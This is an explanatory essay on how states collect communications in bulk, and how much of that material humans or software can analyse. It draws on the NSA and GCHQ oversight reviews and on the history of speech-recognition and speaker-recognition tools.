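# Machine Learning and Bulk Surveillance: Can States Analyse the Communications and Video They Collect?

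## Bulk collection and the steps between a recording and a finding

Signals intelligence is intelligence gathered from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. Outsiders know most about two of the agencies that collect it, the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States and Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) in Britain. A generation ago these agencies worked mostly on letters, landline calls, faxes and telexes. Most communication has since moved onto the internet, and the Intelligence and Security Committee (2015), the group of parliamentarians that oversees Britain's agencies, estimated that the volume of private communications a person produces each day had grown perhaps a hundredfold in 25 years. Cheap storage lets a state keep much of this, along with footage from its cameras, but its analysts can listen to, read or watch only a small fraction.

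In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a large number of the agency's documents, and the American and British governments had to explain publicly what they collected and how. Much of what outsiders know about the process comes from the inquiries that followed.

### Bulk and targeted collection

President Obama's directive on signals intelligence, issued in January 2014, defined bulk collection as the acquisition of large quantities of data without "discriminants", meaning filter terms such as a phone number. It also asked whether software could let the agencies collect more narrowly. A committee of computer scientists, lawyers and former officials took up that question in the National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015) and found the definition flawed. Under it, an agency that kept everything matching the word "Syria" would be doing targeted collection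 because it had used a filter, while an agency that tapped a line carrying only one person's traffic would be doing bulk collection because it needed no filter.

The committee proposed a different test. Collection is bulk if a significant portion of the data an agency keeps has no connection to its current targets, and targeted otherwise, regardless of how much data there is. Suppose police arrest a terrorist and find an email address on his phone. An agency that saves only the mail to and from that address is doing targeted collection, even if some of the correspondents turn out to be harmless. An agency that saves the mail of everyone who uses the same email provider is doing bulk collection. The committee admitted that "significant" is vague and that many cases fall in between. But in a store of a whole country's phone calls, nearly all the data has no connection to current targets. Agencies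 collect in bulk because they usually cannot tell, when a call takes place, whether the people on it will ever be of interest.

Content is what people said or wrote. Metadata is who contacted whom, when, where and for how long. The metadata for a phone call includes the calling number, the called number, the start time and the duration. One of the National Research Council's made-up records shows a three-minute call late in the evening to a number that a phone directory would list as a pizza shop. The distinction between content and metadata is not always clear. In American practice, the subject line of an email counts as content, and the British parliamentarians found that the websites someone visits and the places a phone has been fall into a grey area. A selector is an identifier, such as a phone number or an email address, that an analyst uses to pick out communications.

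Metadata is easier to process automatically than content because it arrives in columns that any database can sort. A person or a program must transcribe recorded speech before a query can find a word in it.

### One phone call

Suppose a shopkeeper in Marseille calls a coffee exporter in Aden and they talk for four minutes in Arabic. An agency wants calls from France to Yemen, which is one of the American committee's examples of a filter. The call must pass through seven steps before it can appear in an intelligence report, and it can be dropped at any of them.

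The first step is acquisition. The call travels as digital traffic mixed in with everyone else's, on one of the high-capacity channels, called bearers, that run through fibre-optic cables. In 2015 a single transatlantic cable might carry 47 bearers of 10 gigabits per second each, and about 100,000 bearers made up the core of the internet. To acquire the call, the agency needs access to the right bearer and equipment that can decode the layers of network protocol down to the audio. GCHQ could access a small percentage of the 100,000, and it used only a fraction of those at any one time because it lacked the resources to process more. It chose them by sampling the traffic for a few seconds or minutes at a time. Most of the world's communications are therefore never acquired, and if the shopkeeper's call crosses a bearer that nobody chose, later analysis cannot recover it.

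The next step is filtering, in which software compares each item with a discriminant as the traffic flows past. The test has to be simple enough to keep up, so in 2015 it could check for a country code but not for the meaning of a conversation. GCHQ ran two main systems. One compared the traffic on all its chosen bearers with a list of selectors belonging to known targets and kept only the matches. The other applied more complicated rules to far fewer bearers and discarded most of the traffic. No person saw what either system discarded. The Intelligence and Security Committee insisted that the selector system was targeted, although British practice classed it as bulk interception. The system was targeted by the American committee's standard, because it kept only the matches. The second system was closer to bulk collection.

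The surviving call is stored with a set deletion date. The American committee counted storage as the moment of collection, though lawyers and agencies have used "collection" in other ways. Audio takes up far more space than call records. According to WKNO's *NSA Can Record, Store Phone Conversations Of Whole Countries* (2014), the *Washington Post* revealed in March 2014 that an NSA programme called MYSTIC could record every phone call in a country and kept the recordings for a month. The NSA kept its records of domestic American calls, which contained only metadata, for five years. Recordings are deleted when the storage period ends, whether or not anyone has played them.

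Processing turns a raw recording into something an analyst can search. A person or program has to identify the language, transcribe the speech and perhaps translate it. If a call misses this step, an analyst who has the shopkeeper's number can still find the recording and play it, but a word search won't find it. To save effort, the National Research Council suggested cascading the filters, starting with a metadata test that takes little computing and running speech recognition only on the calls that pass. Citing the MYSTIC documents, Scuiletti reported for PBS NewsHour that analysts listened to "a fraction of 1 percent" of the calls and sent on millions of voice clippings a month for processing.

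Next, someone must think to search the stored data. An analyst might request every call to or from the Aden number since July, or set up a standing query that runs each day and reports anything new. In GCHQ's second system, automated searches produced a list like search-engine results, and analysts could open only the items on it. Data that matches no query stays in the store until its deletion date. The American committee wrote that queries on bulk data are often so narrow that analysts examine very little of it.

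Say the Aden number was in the phone of a man whom police arrested last week, so that the Marseille call does turn up. Analysis begins, and it is the step that uses up people. Somebody has to decide whether the call is worth playing, play it, and know the case well enough to recognise a remark that matters. The parliamentary committee found that GCHQ could not keep up here even with its selector system, in which every item related to a known target. Analysts had to carry out triage, ranking the material so as to examine only a small part of it, and they never looked at the vast majority of the items. (The published text leaves out the percentage on security grounds.)

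The last step is the report. If the two of them talked about coffee, the analyst rules out the shopkeeper's number and writes nothing. Otherwise, the analyst writes up what was said for colleagues, police or ministers. An NSA analyst would normally mask the name of any American in the report.

### A million hours a day

Agencies keep the real volumes secret, so this example uses an invented country with 20 million phone users who each spend six minutes a day on calls. Together they spend 120 million minutes, or two million hours, on calls each day. Each call has two people on it, so the recordings total one million hours a day.

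Pausing, rewinding and taking notes limit even a good listener to about five hours of audio in a shift. At that rate the country would need 200,000 listeners to hear everything, or one for every hundred phone users, without allowing for days off. An agency with 2,000 listeners would hear one per cent of the calls, which is a larger share than MYSTIC's analysts heard. If the agency kept each recording for thirty days, it would hold 30 million hours at any time and delete a million hours a day, 99 per cent of them unheard.

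Whether this matters depends on what the agency wants the store for, and it has two quite different uses.

In the first, the agency already suspects someone and looks that person up. Police find a phone number, and an analyst types it in. If the suspect's calls average six minutes a day, the past thirty days of calls last three hours, and one listener can hear them all in one shift. If the suspect has spoken to twenty people, their calls add another 60 hours, or twelve shifts. If each of those twenty has twenty further contacts, that adds 400 people, 1,200 hours and 240 shifts, and the analyst will want some way of choosing among them.

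The NSA told the National Research Council that three techniques account for most of its use of metadata. One is tracing contacts outward in this way. Another is finding the new phone of a suspect who has discarded the old one, by looking for a number in contact with many of the same people. The third is checking a list of numbers from an investigation against the stored records to see which look dangerous. All three start from a known identifier. In 2012 the NSA used fewer than 300 identifiers as starting points for searching its records of domestic American calls.

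Lookup requires only old-fashioned computing. Software matches numbers and counts contacts, and it does not need to interpret what anyone said. But lookup does depend on stored records of the past. A MYSTIC manager compared the programme to a time machine because analysts could replay the calls of someone who had not interested them when the calls took place. The American committee concluded that no software could fully replace a bulk store for answering such questions about the past.

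Lookup still takes more labour as the list of suspects grows. If the invented country's agency wanted to hear every call by 10,000 suspects, it would have 1,000 hours of calls a day to get through and need 200 listeners. GCHQ's backlog shows that a real agency can fall behind on its known targets. But a government can staff an office of 200, so the work is possible without automation, though automation makes it quicker.

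In the second use, the agency is looking for someone nobody suspects, so it has no number to search for. In the opening statement of its *Privacy and Security Inquiry* (2015), the UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee described bulk interception as primarily a tool for this kind of discovery, on the grounds that an agency can aim targeted interception only at threats it already knows about. The committee considered the capability essential and said it had seen cases in which bulk interception exposed plots that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

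Discovery in the invented country would require a person or a program to go through all one million hours every day and judge each call, including those in which the plotters talk as if they were planning a wedding. Stopping halfway would not help much because, as the National Research Council put it, analysts cannot know whether the haystack contains the needle without analysing all of it, so they never know when to stop adding hay. GCHQ's second system partly avoided this problem by searching for a type of communication instead of a person, and by combining several criteria to reduce the number of irrelevant items flagged. But somebody had to write those criteria in advance, and the searches would miss a plotter whose habits the writer had not foreseen.

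Lookup therefore needs only 200 listeners in the example above, because the work grows with the number of suspects. Discovery needs 200,000, because the work grows with the population. No agency will hire that many, so discovery from the content of calls can happen at scale only if machines do most of the listening.

Two kinds of program could do some of the listeners' work. A machine-learning classifier is a program that people train on labelled examples until it can sort new items into categories or score them, for instance by how closely a call resembles earlier calls that turned out to matter. A large language model is a machine-learning model trained on vast amounts of text. It can follow instructions in ordinary language to summarise or translate a transcript, or to answer questions about it. The American committee, writing before present-day large language models existed, thought automatic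 analysis was unlikely to replace human analysis but might be a useful supplement. States can already record the calls, but they don't have enough people to listen to them. In the invented country, machine learning would have to make up for a daily shortage of 200,000 listeners.

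## What bulk collection produced when people did the analysis

American and British agencies kept large stores of bulk data for more than a decade before software could do much of the analysis, so there is some record of what such stores yield when people do it. Snowden's leaks in 2013 started a public argument over that record. Officials credited bulk collection with stopping terrorist attacks. Critics, some of them retired from the NSA, answered that it had overwhelmed the analysts who were supposed to stop them. Reviewers with security clearance then examined secret files in both countries, and their conclusions seem at first to contradict each other.

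### The haystack argument

Keith Alexander, who directed the NSA from 2005 to 2014, gave the best-known defence of bulk collection at a security conference in 2013. "You need the haystack to find the needle," he said. On this view, an agency that has kept everyone's calls can go back to the ones in which a suspect met his recruiter or chose his target, which it would have missed if it had started recording only once it suspected him. The Intercept later quoted the remark alongside complaints from Alexander's own analysts.

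The argument for bulk collection is much stronger for lookup than for discovery. Extra records add almost no work for an analyst searching for a known phone number, but they add to the work of anyone looking for an unknown plotter.

The National Research Council committee made a more careful version of the lookup argument when it found that no software can fully replace a bulk store. The committee noted that analysts may need old records even without a new suspect. For instance, if a country without nuclear weapons starts trying to build them, analysts will want old traffic that they had no reason to target at the time.

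This finding doesn't show that bulk collection had caught anyone, because the committee's instructions told it not to address the value of signals intelligence, as the National Research Council explained in its preface. The committee wrote that analysts would lose some information if bulk collection stopped, but that it need not continue. It also listed partial substitutes: an agency could reuse data from earlier targeted collection, query records that phone companies keep anyway, or add new targets quickly enough to catch the next similar event. These work if events repeat and the agency has time to wait, so they would not help with a unique event or an imminent attack. The committee looked for a general measure of when a substitute would be good enough and could not find one.

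### Britain's review of its bulk powers

In 2016, under pressure from the opposition and campaigners, the British government asked David Anderson, the barrister who served as independent reviewer of terrorism laws, to examine the operational case for the agencies' bulk powers, including what bulk collection had achieved. Parliament was then debating a bill to put those powers on a clear legal footing. Liberty (2016), one of the campaigning groups, cautiously welcomed the decision and noted that Anderson delivered his final report two months after the government published his terms of reference.

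For *Report of the Bulk Powers Review*, Anderson (2016) recruited three people who already held high security clearance: a former technology director of GCHQ, a former intelligence director of the National Crime Agency, and a barrister with long experience challenging secret evidence on behalf of suspects. He writes that he put the agencies to "strict proof" of their claims, whatever earlier reviewers had accepted. The team examined about 60 case studies, read intelligence reports from the time, and questioned some 85 officials. It asked whether a less intrusive technique would have worked in the cases it examined closely. Anderson also asked for internal papers, including any that would hurt the agencies' case, and the agencies provided them unredacted.

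He tested whether a bulk power had made a "significant contribution" to identifying a person of interest, understanding a threat or acting against it. He did not require proof that the power had stopped a plot by itself, because investigators nearly always combine several sources. His instructions left Parliament to decide whether the benefits justified the intrusion, and he did no formal cost-benefit analysis.

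The table sets out his verdicts. MI5 is Britain's domestic security service and MI6 its foreign intelligence service.

| Power | What the agencies obtain | Use at the time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk interception | Content and metadata of traffic passing through cables | Just under half of GCHQ's intelligence reports drew on it | Proven, and vital across GCHQ's work |
| Bulk acquisition | Metadata in bulk from phone and internet companies | About 5 per cent of GCHQ's reports drew on it; MI5 made 20,042 applications to see the data in 2015 | Proven, chiefly for speed and complex analysis |
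| Bulk personal datasets | Databases about large numbers of people | Daily, mostly by MI5 and MI6 | Proven, chiefly for working out who someone is |
| Bulk equipment interference | Data from hacking many devices | Never used | A case in principle, not yet proven |

The case studies show how the agencies used the data. After terrorist attacks in France, GCHQ sorted about 1,600 phone numbers, email addresses and other leads within days to see which might point to further attacks. Asking foreign companies about each one, usually through a partner agency, could have taken many months. During the war in Afghanistan, GCHQ analysed metadata to locate hostages within 72 hours of their capture. The kidnappers' intercepted conversations then indicated that the hostages' lives were in imminent danger, and British forces rescued them. Anderson thought it highly likely that one or more would otherwise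 have died. MI5 used personal datasets to identify one extremist among some 27,000 people. Anderson also counted some results as useful because they ruled out a threat. When a caller threatened an embassy in London in 2014, MI5 quickly matched the phone to a known hoaxer, which saved the police an expensive response.

In most of these cases, analysts already had a lead and looked it up in the data, but a few began without one. In one of these, GCHQ searched bulk data for patterns of behaviour typical of people planning an operation and found an email address in contact with someone in Britain. Police arrested that person and several associates. Anderson wrote that the members of this cell would not otherwise have come to light, and that a real threat of mass casualties had been averted. He could not publish the details.

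Liberty argued that targeted data would have been enough in some of the published cases, because investigators could have started with known extremists in Syria and traced their contacts. Anderson answered that contact tracing finds only people who are in touch with a known suspect, and only through the same kind of communication. He reported that the extremists in question were switching between communication methods to hide, which the agencies had left out of the public summary Liberty had to rely on. This is a good answer if his facts are right, but nobody without security clearance can check them.

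### Complaints from inside the agencies

The critics' best evidence came from the agencies' own staff. In about a dozen of the documents Snowden leaked, NSA employees worried about the volume of data. One of these, an instalment of the agency's internal column *The SIGINT Philosopher* (2011), compared the analyst to a shopper so bewildered by jams, jellies and fruit spreads that he buys nothing, and called the condition "analysis paralysis". It ended with a plea not to enlarge the haystacks unnecessarily.

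A year later another analyst told a parable about two men who buy melons for a dollar each, sell them for a dollar each, and wonder whether they need a bigger truck. The analyst had spent a day trying to find out which sources of phone metadata mattered most, in case the agency ran out of room and had to switch one off, but nobody had the figures. People at the agency had a running joke that the only way to find out was to shut a source off and see who complained.

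The Intercept, which published these documents in 2015, noted that some of the writers thought the NSA was coping. But senior staff described the same pressure. In 2011 a deputy director of the NSA's signals intelligence branch said that the system held two petabytes at any time, that a terabyte would soon be arriving every second, and that existing processes could not handle it.

Analysts made a more specific complaint about MUSCULAR, a joint programme in which the NSA and GCHQ copied traffic passing between the data centres of Google and Yahoo. Bulk transfers of Yahoo mailboxes made up about a quarter of the programme's daily intake. In an internal report that the *Washington Post* published in 2013, NSA analysts objected that these transfers had too little intelligence value to justify their volume.

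A GCHQ training presentation gave an example of the problem. An analyst who receives three leads, one of them interesting, may have time to follow it up. Three hundred leads, ten of them interesting, are "probably not much use". If she can check only three a day and picks them at random, she will find an interesting one about once in ten days instead of every day.

William Binney, who retired from the NSA in 2001 as a technical director, turned such complaints into a general case against bulk collection. He told a British parliamentary committee that it "inundates analysts with too much data" and that people had died as a result, beginning with the attacks of 11 September 2001. He proposed what he called smart collection, in which software discards useless material as early as possible. He and three former colleagues described an earlier system, THINTHREAD, in a memo to President Obama, which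 Consortium News published as *NSA Insiders Reveal What Went Wrong* (2014). Binney and two of the others had devised THINTHREAD at the NSA before 2001. It linked a target's records across separate databases and encrypted information about Americans until a judge approved access. It cost about $3 million to build. The agency instead chose TRAILBLAZER, a contractor's programme with a budget of $3.8 billion, and abandoned it in 2006 without a working component.

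The memo's signatories had lost a contest inside the agency, which may have biased their account. But their remedy, THINTHREAD, was meant to analyse billions of records quickly, so Binney was objecting to collection without good filters, not to automatic analysis.

Two former GCHQ officials disputed Binney's account. David Pepper, a former director, told Parliament that collecting only on known targets would make it impossible to work backwards from a new threat to the network behind it. David Wells, a former intelligence officer, compared bulk data to Google, which indexes an enormous amount but usually puts the answer on the first page. Google can do that because users type in what they want, so the comparison holds for lookup but is little help in judging discovery. Anderson's team questioned GCHQ about Binney's evidence and saw no sign that the volume was counter-productive. But Anderson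 called Binney "plainly correct" that an agency works better the faster it reduces what people have to analyse.

### Missed attacks

Critics often point to attacks that happened even though an agency held relevant data. In November 2008 gunmen from the Pakistani group Lashkar-e-Taiba killed more than 160 people in Mumbai. *Electronic Surveillance Failures Leading up to the 2008 Mumbai Terrorist Attacks* (Schneier, 2015) reproduces parts of a *New York Times* investigation based on leaked documents and interviews with former officials. Intelligence agencies had intercepted pieces of the plot, but nobody put them together. One former American official who had seen the intelligence said that the people responsible "either weren't looking or didn't understand what it all meant". Charles Faddis, a retired CIA counterterrorism chief, said that agencies never properly review much of what they collect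 and that he could not remember a plot that signals intelligence alone had stopped.

Collecting less data would not necessarily have saved anyone in Mumbai, because a smaller store might have left out the intercepts that, in hindsight, revealed the plot. The reporters noted that agencies can miss a clue because they don't watch its source closely, don't connect it with other information, or don't pick it out from everything else. Only the last is clearly a problem of volume.

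The other well-known examples have the same weakness. Snowden pointed out that the men behind recent attacks in France, Canada and Australia had been under surveillance beforehand. But an agency that collected only on known targets would have had their data too, and could have failed in the same way. In the memo by Binney and his colleagues, Thomas Drake, one of the signatories, wrote that before the 2001 attacks the NSA had the content of calls between a hijacker living in San Diego and an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen, and did not pass it on to other agencies. If so, the NSA had found the relevant information but failed to share it. To show that bulk collection led to deaths, a critic would need a case in which analysts missed a plotter because irrelevant material took up their time. That may well have happened, but neither the Mumbai extracts nor Snowden's list shows it.

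### The American phone-records programme

The clearest negative finding concerns the records of domestic American calls that the NSA collected under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent bipartisan agency with five members, reported on the programme in January 2014. The members had access to classified briefings and examined how the programme worked, whether it was lawful, and what it had achieved.

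The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could not identify a single case involving a threat to the United States in which the NSA's bulk collection of phone records had made "a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation". It knew of no case in which the programme had directly helped to uncover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack. Dilanian (2014), in *NSA dissenters warned of possible privacy backlash in 2009*, reported for the Associated Press that the government could name only one terrorism case that had come to light purely through a match in the phone records. The defendant was a San Diego cab driver who received six years in prison for sending money to al-Qaeda's Somali affiliate.

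The board found two modest uses. The records sometimes supplied extra leads about the contacts of people already under suspicion, though this mostly duplicated the FBI's own work. They could also show that a foreign plot had no American connection, which saved investigators wasted effort. The board doubted that the second use could justify collecting everyone's call records, and it recommended that the government end the programme (quoted in Courthouse News). In 2015 Congress replaced it with a system in which phone companies kept the records and the NSA queried them.

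Some officials had reached a similar view much earlier. Dilanian reported that a senior NSA executive and others argued in 2009 that the programme's intelligence value did not justify the scandal that would follow if it became public. They proposed leaving the records with the phone companies. Alexander told Dilanian that the executive had "some great points", but he and the White House kept the programme. But according to the memo by Binney and his colleagues, Alexander publicly told Congress that bulk collection had thwarted 54 terrorist plots, then had to reduce the number to one under questioning.

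In July 2014 the board reported far more favourably on a different programme, under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. In this programme the NSA chooses particular foreigners abroad and obtains the content of their calls and emails with the compelled help of American companies. The board's members found that it had contributed substantially to fighting terrorism and had led to the discovery of previously unknown plots. More than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism drew on it, and the share had risen every year. The members were not surprised that surveillance of particular people, chosen for a reason, yielded "a good deal of information".

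The two programmes differed in too many other ways for the board's findings to show that targeted collection works better than bulk collection. The targeted programme collected what people said, while the phone-records programme collected only which numbers they called. The targeted programme covered foreigners abroad, whom the NSA exists to monitor, while the phone-records programme covered Americans, whom the FBI was already investigating. The phone records were also badly incomplete, because the programme missed most mobile calls. Officials told the *Washington Post* in 2014 that it captured less than 30 per cent of American call data.

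### Why the reviewers disagreed

Anderson accepted the board's finding about Section 215 but said it did not apply to Britain. Britain's bulk acquisition programme was similar in kind, but it could cover emails, texts and phone locations as well as calls, and the law allowed analysts to do much more with them. The NSA could search its records only by tracing contacts outward from a number it had reason to link to terrorism, and it did so for about 300 numbers in 2012. GCHQ used its bulk acquisition data heavily every day, and identified 141,251 addresses or identifiers of interest from it in 2015.

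The reviewers also reached different verdicts partly because they judged success by different standards. The board asked whether the records had changed the outcome of an investigation, while Anderson asked whether they had contributed significantly at any stage, including when ruling people out early on. By his standard, the case of the embassy hoaxer counts as a success. The board saw much the same benefit in the American programme but gave it little weight and called the programme's value minimal.

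In Britain, "bulk interception" includes GCHQ's selector system, which counts as targeted by the National Research Council's standard and which Anderson compared to Section 702. He said that this system and the broader one had both made a significant contribution, but he published no breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the success he credited to bulk interception came from a system that Americans would call targeted.

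Anderson wrote that a few well-documented successes are not enough for a fair judgement, which also needs evidence of failures. When he asked for that evidence, he found that the agencies had made little attempt to measure how often bulk interception failed. Managers told him that analysts kept searching until they got an answer, and he had the impression that the value of the power had seemed too obvious to need measuring. The agencies had also chosen the cases they presented. His review is therefore good evidence that bulk data has sometimes been decisive and that the agencies rely on it heavily, but much weaker evidence of how often it helps. The figure of almost half of GCHQ's reports also shows reliance, since an agency that has built its work around one source will cite it often.

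The argument for necessity rests on individual cases, some of them persuasive. For example, it would be hard to check 1,600 foreign leads in a few days by writing to phone companies. Other cases depend on Anderson's word that no alternative existed. He added that he had seen only a small sample and that other methods would certainly be appropriate in some circumstances.

### Which findings depended on human attention

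Some of this evidence reflects a shortage of analysts, and it might look different if software did more of the work. The GCHQ presentation is the clearest example. Suppose a program examined the three hundred leads first, kept all ten interesting ones, and discarded 93 per cent of the dull ones. About thirty leads would remain, and an analyst checking three a day would again find one interesting lead a day. The larger pile would then be an advantage, because it would give her enough leads for ten days instead of one. Software that reviewed material first would also weaken Faddis's complaint that agencies never properly review much of what they hold.

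Scarce labour may also have limited analysts to the content that metadata led them to. Of Anderson's thirteen interception cases, seven relied on metadata alone, six on both metadata and content, and none on content alone. GCHQ told him that metadata had almost always been crucial in getting content in front of an analyst. Yet two thirds of its highest-grade reporting from intercepted material was based on content. This pattern would be expected if content is often more revealing but people can read or hear only the small part that metadata points them to. Anderson did not draw that inference, and encryption and the choice of cases may explain some of the pattern. If the inference is right, software that could search speech and text directly might uncover material that analysts in 2016 had no practical way to reach.

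The Section 215 findings would change much less. Analysts started from only about 300 numbers a year, so they were not overwhelmed. The programme achieved little because its records were incomplete and overlapped with the FBI's work, and faster analysis would not have fixed either problem. But the rules barred the NSA from searching all the stored records for suspicious patterns, so the board's report does not show what such a search would have found.

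Mumbai falls in between. If nobody was examining the intercepts, software that processed all of them might have helped. If people examined them but did not understand them, the software would have had to interpret them better than those people did, or at least connect the relevant ones. Software also cannot combine intelligence held by different agencies unless officials allow the agencies to share it.

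A record of the past is valuable however much of it analysts can examine, because they cannot analyse data that was never kept. Automation could still reduce the need for bulk storage. The National Research Council suggested that agencies might use machine learning to limit collection to data likely to prove valuable, and might use automated procedures to add new targets faster. An agency could also use the same technology to exploit more of what it collects.

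An NSA columnist wrote in "Cognitive Overflow?" that added computing power, often intended to automate some of the work, had in many respects demanded more of people's attention. If the average call in the invented country lasts four minutes, there are 15 million calls a day. A program that flagged one call in 10,000 would flag 1,500 a day, nearly as many as the leads GCHQ sorted after the French attacks. Twenty people could listen to them all in one shift. Investigating the callers would take far more people, and MI5 told Anderson that it was likely to have only several hundred international terrorism investigations running at any one time.

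## Turning recorded speech and foreign languages into searchable text

A program that flags calls by what people said needs a transcript, which speech recognition software produces from the recording. Machine translation puts the transcript into a language the analyst can read, and speaker recognition software uses the recording to estimate who is talking. All three make mistakes, which limit what a later search can find.

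### From sound to text

A typical modern speech recogniser cuts a recording into slices a few hundredths of a second long and measures how much energy each slice has at each frequency. A neural network called an encoder converts these measurements into numbers that represent the sounds in their context. Another network, the decoder, then writes the transcript one word or part of a word at a time, choosing whichever best fits both the audio and the words it has already written. This lets it choose between "there" and "their", which sound the same. But because it relies partly on which words are likely to follow one another, it can also write a fluent sentence that nobody spoke.

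Both networks learn from recordings paired with transcripts. To build its recogniser, EchoNova, a Dubai company that sells automated Arabic phone agents, had more than 100 annotators from across the Arab world transcribe speech by hand and reviewers check their work. It added thousands of hours of web audio with less reliable labels (Khaled, Abd-Elnaser and colleagues, *Sada-ASR*, 2026).

Researchers score a transcript by its word error rate. They compare it with a careful human transcript and count the words that the software replaced (substitutions), left out (deletions) and added (insertions):

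word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken

If a caller says "bring the van to the north gate at nine" and the software writes "bring a van to the north at nine today", it has replaced "the" with "a", dropped "gate" and added "today". Three errors in nine spoken words give a word error rate of 33 per cent. The rate can exceed 100 per cent because added words count as errors but not as spoken words. It also treats all words alike. An analyst would hardly notice "a" in place of "the", but without "gate" she might send a team to the wrong place.

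### What the NSA's speech tools did

In May 2015 The Intercept published documents from Snowden's archive that trace the NSA's speech tools back more than a decade. According to *Technology to Help Transcribers*, a 2003 article in the agency's internal newsletter, a program called FORESTPROWL was to produce a "diary" of the phonemes, or basic units of speech, in each recording rather than a full transcript. Another program would score the diaries against analysts' criteria so that transcribers could start with the most promising files.

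A prototype called RHINEHART followed in 2004. In *For Media Mining, the Future Is Now!*, Picone (2006) told NSA colleagues that analysts could search calls for words such as "detonator" or "hydrogen peroxide", either as the calls arrived or across months of stored traffic. Persian-speaking analysts who searched for "negotiations" or "America" found a call about forming the new Iraqi government and transcribed it in full. A successor, VoiceRT, was due to start in Baghdad in September 2006, and its designers intended it to index a million recordings a day. By 2013 the NSA was replacing VoiceRT with SPIRITFIRE.

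The newsletter articles promoted the tools as well as described them. The NSA's *For Media Mining, the Future Is Now! (conclusion)* (2006) promised that one analyst would sort through millions of recordings a day, and that the agency could collect far more without adding to analysts' workload. Five years later, an NSA language analyst who had helped introduce the tools in Mexico and Afghanistan wrote in *Finding Nuggets — Quickly — in a Heap of Voice Collection* (2011) that there were still "not enough talented language analysts to process everything we collect".

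A secret British report, the SIRDCC Speech Technology Working Group's *SIRDCC Speech Technology WG assessment of current STT technology* (2009), compared the accuracy of three commercial speech recognisers on 56 hours of intercepted speech, mostly in Northern Irish accents. The best was Byblos, which the NSA also used. Its word error rate was 63 per cent, which later tuning reduced to 60. The worst system's error rate was 101 per cent. Before GCHQ trained Byblos on this kind of speech, part of its output for one call read "critical credit book books post post purple". After training, it got "call maybe some" and "morning" right, but produced "on the fariones" where the speaker had said "to Derry and".

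The officials concluded that such transcripts had no value on their own. Yet GCHQ had reliably detected phone numbers spoken by Caribbean drug runners, using a version of Byblos with an error rate above 100 per cent. Engineers had biased its language model, the component that estimates which word sequences are likely, towards strings of digits. The software only had to recognise when somebody was reading out a number, not follow the conversation.

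Keyword search works for a similar reason. A call about a bomb will probably contain the word several times, and the search finds the call if the transcript gets the word right just once. The analyst then plays the recording, so the transcript serves as an index, not as evidence. Thomas Drake, the former NSA executive, told The Intercept that even an imperfect transcript was far more accessible than audio because he could "search against it."

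In August 2010, an American listening post in Mexico City used keyword search to find a call about a bomb threat, according to the NSA's *SIGINTers Use Human Language Technology to Great Advantage* (2010). Somebody had reported a bomb in a car that turned out to belong to an American embassy official, but the police found none. Analysts searched more than 1,300 conversations from two days for the word "bomba" and got 40 results. The third was a call by a Mexican security official who was investigating the threat. Finding it took less than four minutes, when it would otherwise have taken all the site's linguists most of a day.

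The search cut the number of calls to review by about 97 per cent, but the analysts already knew which word to look for, and the article does not report how many relevant calls the search missed. The recording they found was of an investigator, not the person who had made the threat.

The documents do not show how often the agency used these tools on Americans. Robert Litt, then the intelligence community's chief lawyer, complained that reporters had confused what the NSA could do with what the law allowed. The Intercept (2015) reported in a follow-up that when reporters asked him how the law limited the use of speech-to-text, he would not acknowledge that the techniques existed.

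### Matching a voice to a person

Speaker recognition analyses the sound of a voice rather than the words spoken. Pitch, the shape of the mouth, the length of the larynx and habits of speech all affect how someone sounds. Software turns these features into a numerical model, often called a voiceprint, and scores its similarity to other voiceprints in a database. The model becomes more reliable with more samples of a person's speech, but noise or a recording made under different conditions from the stored samples makes it less reliable.

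The Intercept (2018) described an internal NSA memo from 2006 that used the case of Ronald Pelton, a former NSA analyst, to illustrate speaker recognition. The FBI recorded him arranging a visit to the Soviet embassy in 1980 but could not identify him, and he sold secrets for another five years. In 2006 NSA analysts matched old recordings of his voice to one another, and the memo argued that the technology could have led to his early arrest. Speaker recognition can link recordings of an unknown person, but it can identify them only if a sample of their voice is already labelled with their name, so an early arrest would have required a labelled sample of Pelton's voice in 1980.

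Speaker recognition is mainly useful for finding people whose voices an agency already has on record. It can find a suspect again after he changes phones, even if he switches languages or uses code words. The NSA's *How Is Human Language Technology Progressing?* (2011) reported that French analysts in Afghanistan had recently found known speakers on new numbers. Analysts in Georgia could still find target speakers in radio traffic, even though noise seriously degraded the tools' overall results.

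Some targets noticed the surveillance, and from 2007 analysts found that people in Yemen, Afghanistan and elsewhere were altering the pitch of their voices, sometimes making them unnaturally high. By 2010 the NSA had software that detected this alteration. It scanned more than a million recordings from Yemen and found at least 80 modified voices, which reportedly led agents to suspects using several new phone numbers.

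Searching a whole country for one voice is much harder than searching one group's calls. The invented country has 15 million calls a day, so 30 million voices. If the software wrongly matched one voice in 10,000 to a given suspect, it would produce 3,000 wrong matches a day. The known uses were usually narrower. During Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's visit to New York in 2007, the NSA looked for important speakers on the phones of a 143-person Iranian delegation. But GCHQ once ran a system aimed at Afghan drug traffickers on the communications of an entire postal district.

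Software also has to separate the people on a call before it can identify who said what. In CALLHOME, a standard collection of telephone conversations in five languages, people talk over each other for about 12.6 per cent of the speech. *Benchmarking Diarization Models* (2025) found that programs that separate speakers most commonly failed by missing speech altogether. An agency can avoid some of these problems by recording each end of the line separately. The British officials suspected that their error rates were high partly because their recordings merged the two sides.

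### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Speech recognisers now get roughly one word in ten to one in seven wrong on ordinary English phone calls. Chattopadhyay, Erdmann and Ostendorf (2026), in *Beyond Fresh Starts*, tested two models on American telephone conversations, with funding from IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm. The error rate was 10 to 12 per cent on Switchboard, which had supplied some of the models' training data, and 14 to 15 per cent on CALLHOME, which had not. These models transcribe live speech with almost no delay, but an agency with stored recordings could use slower software that takes the whole call into account.

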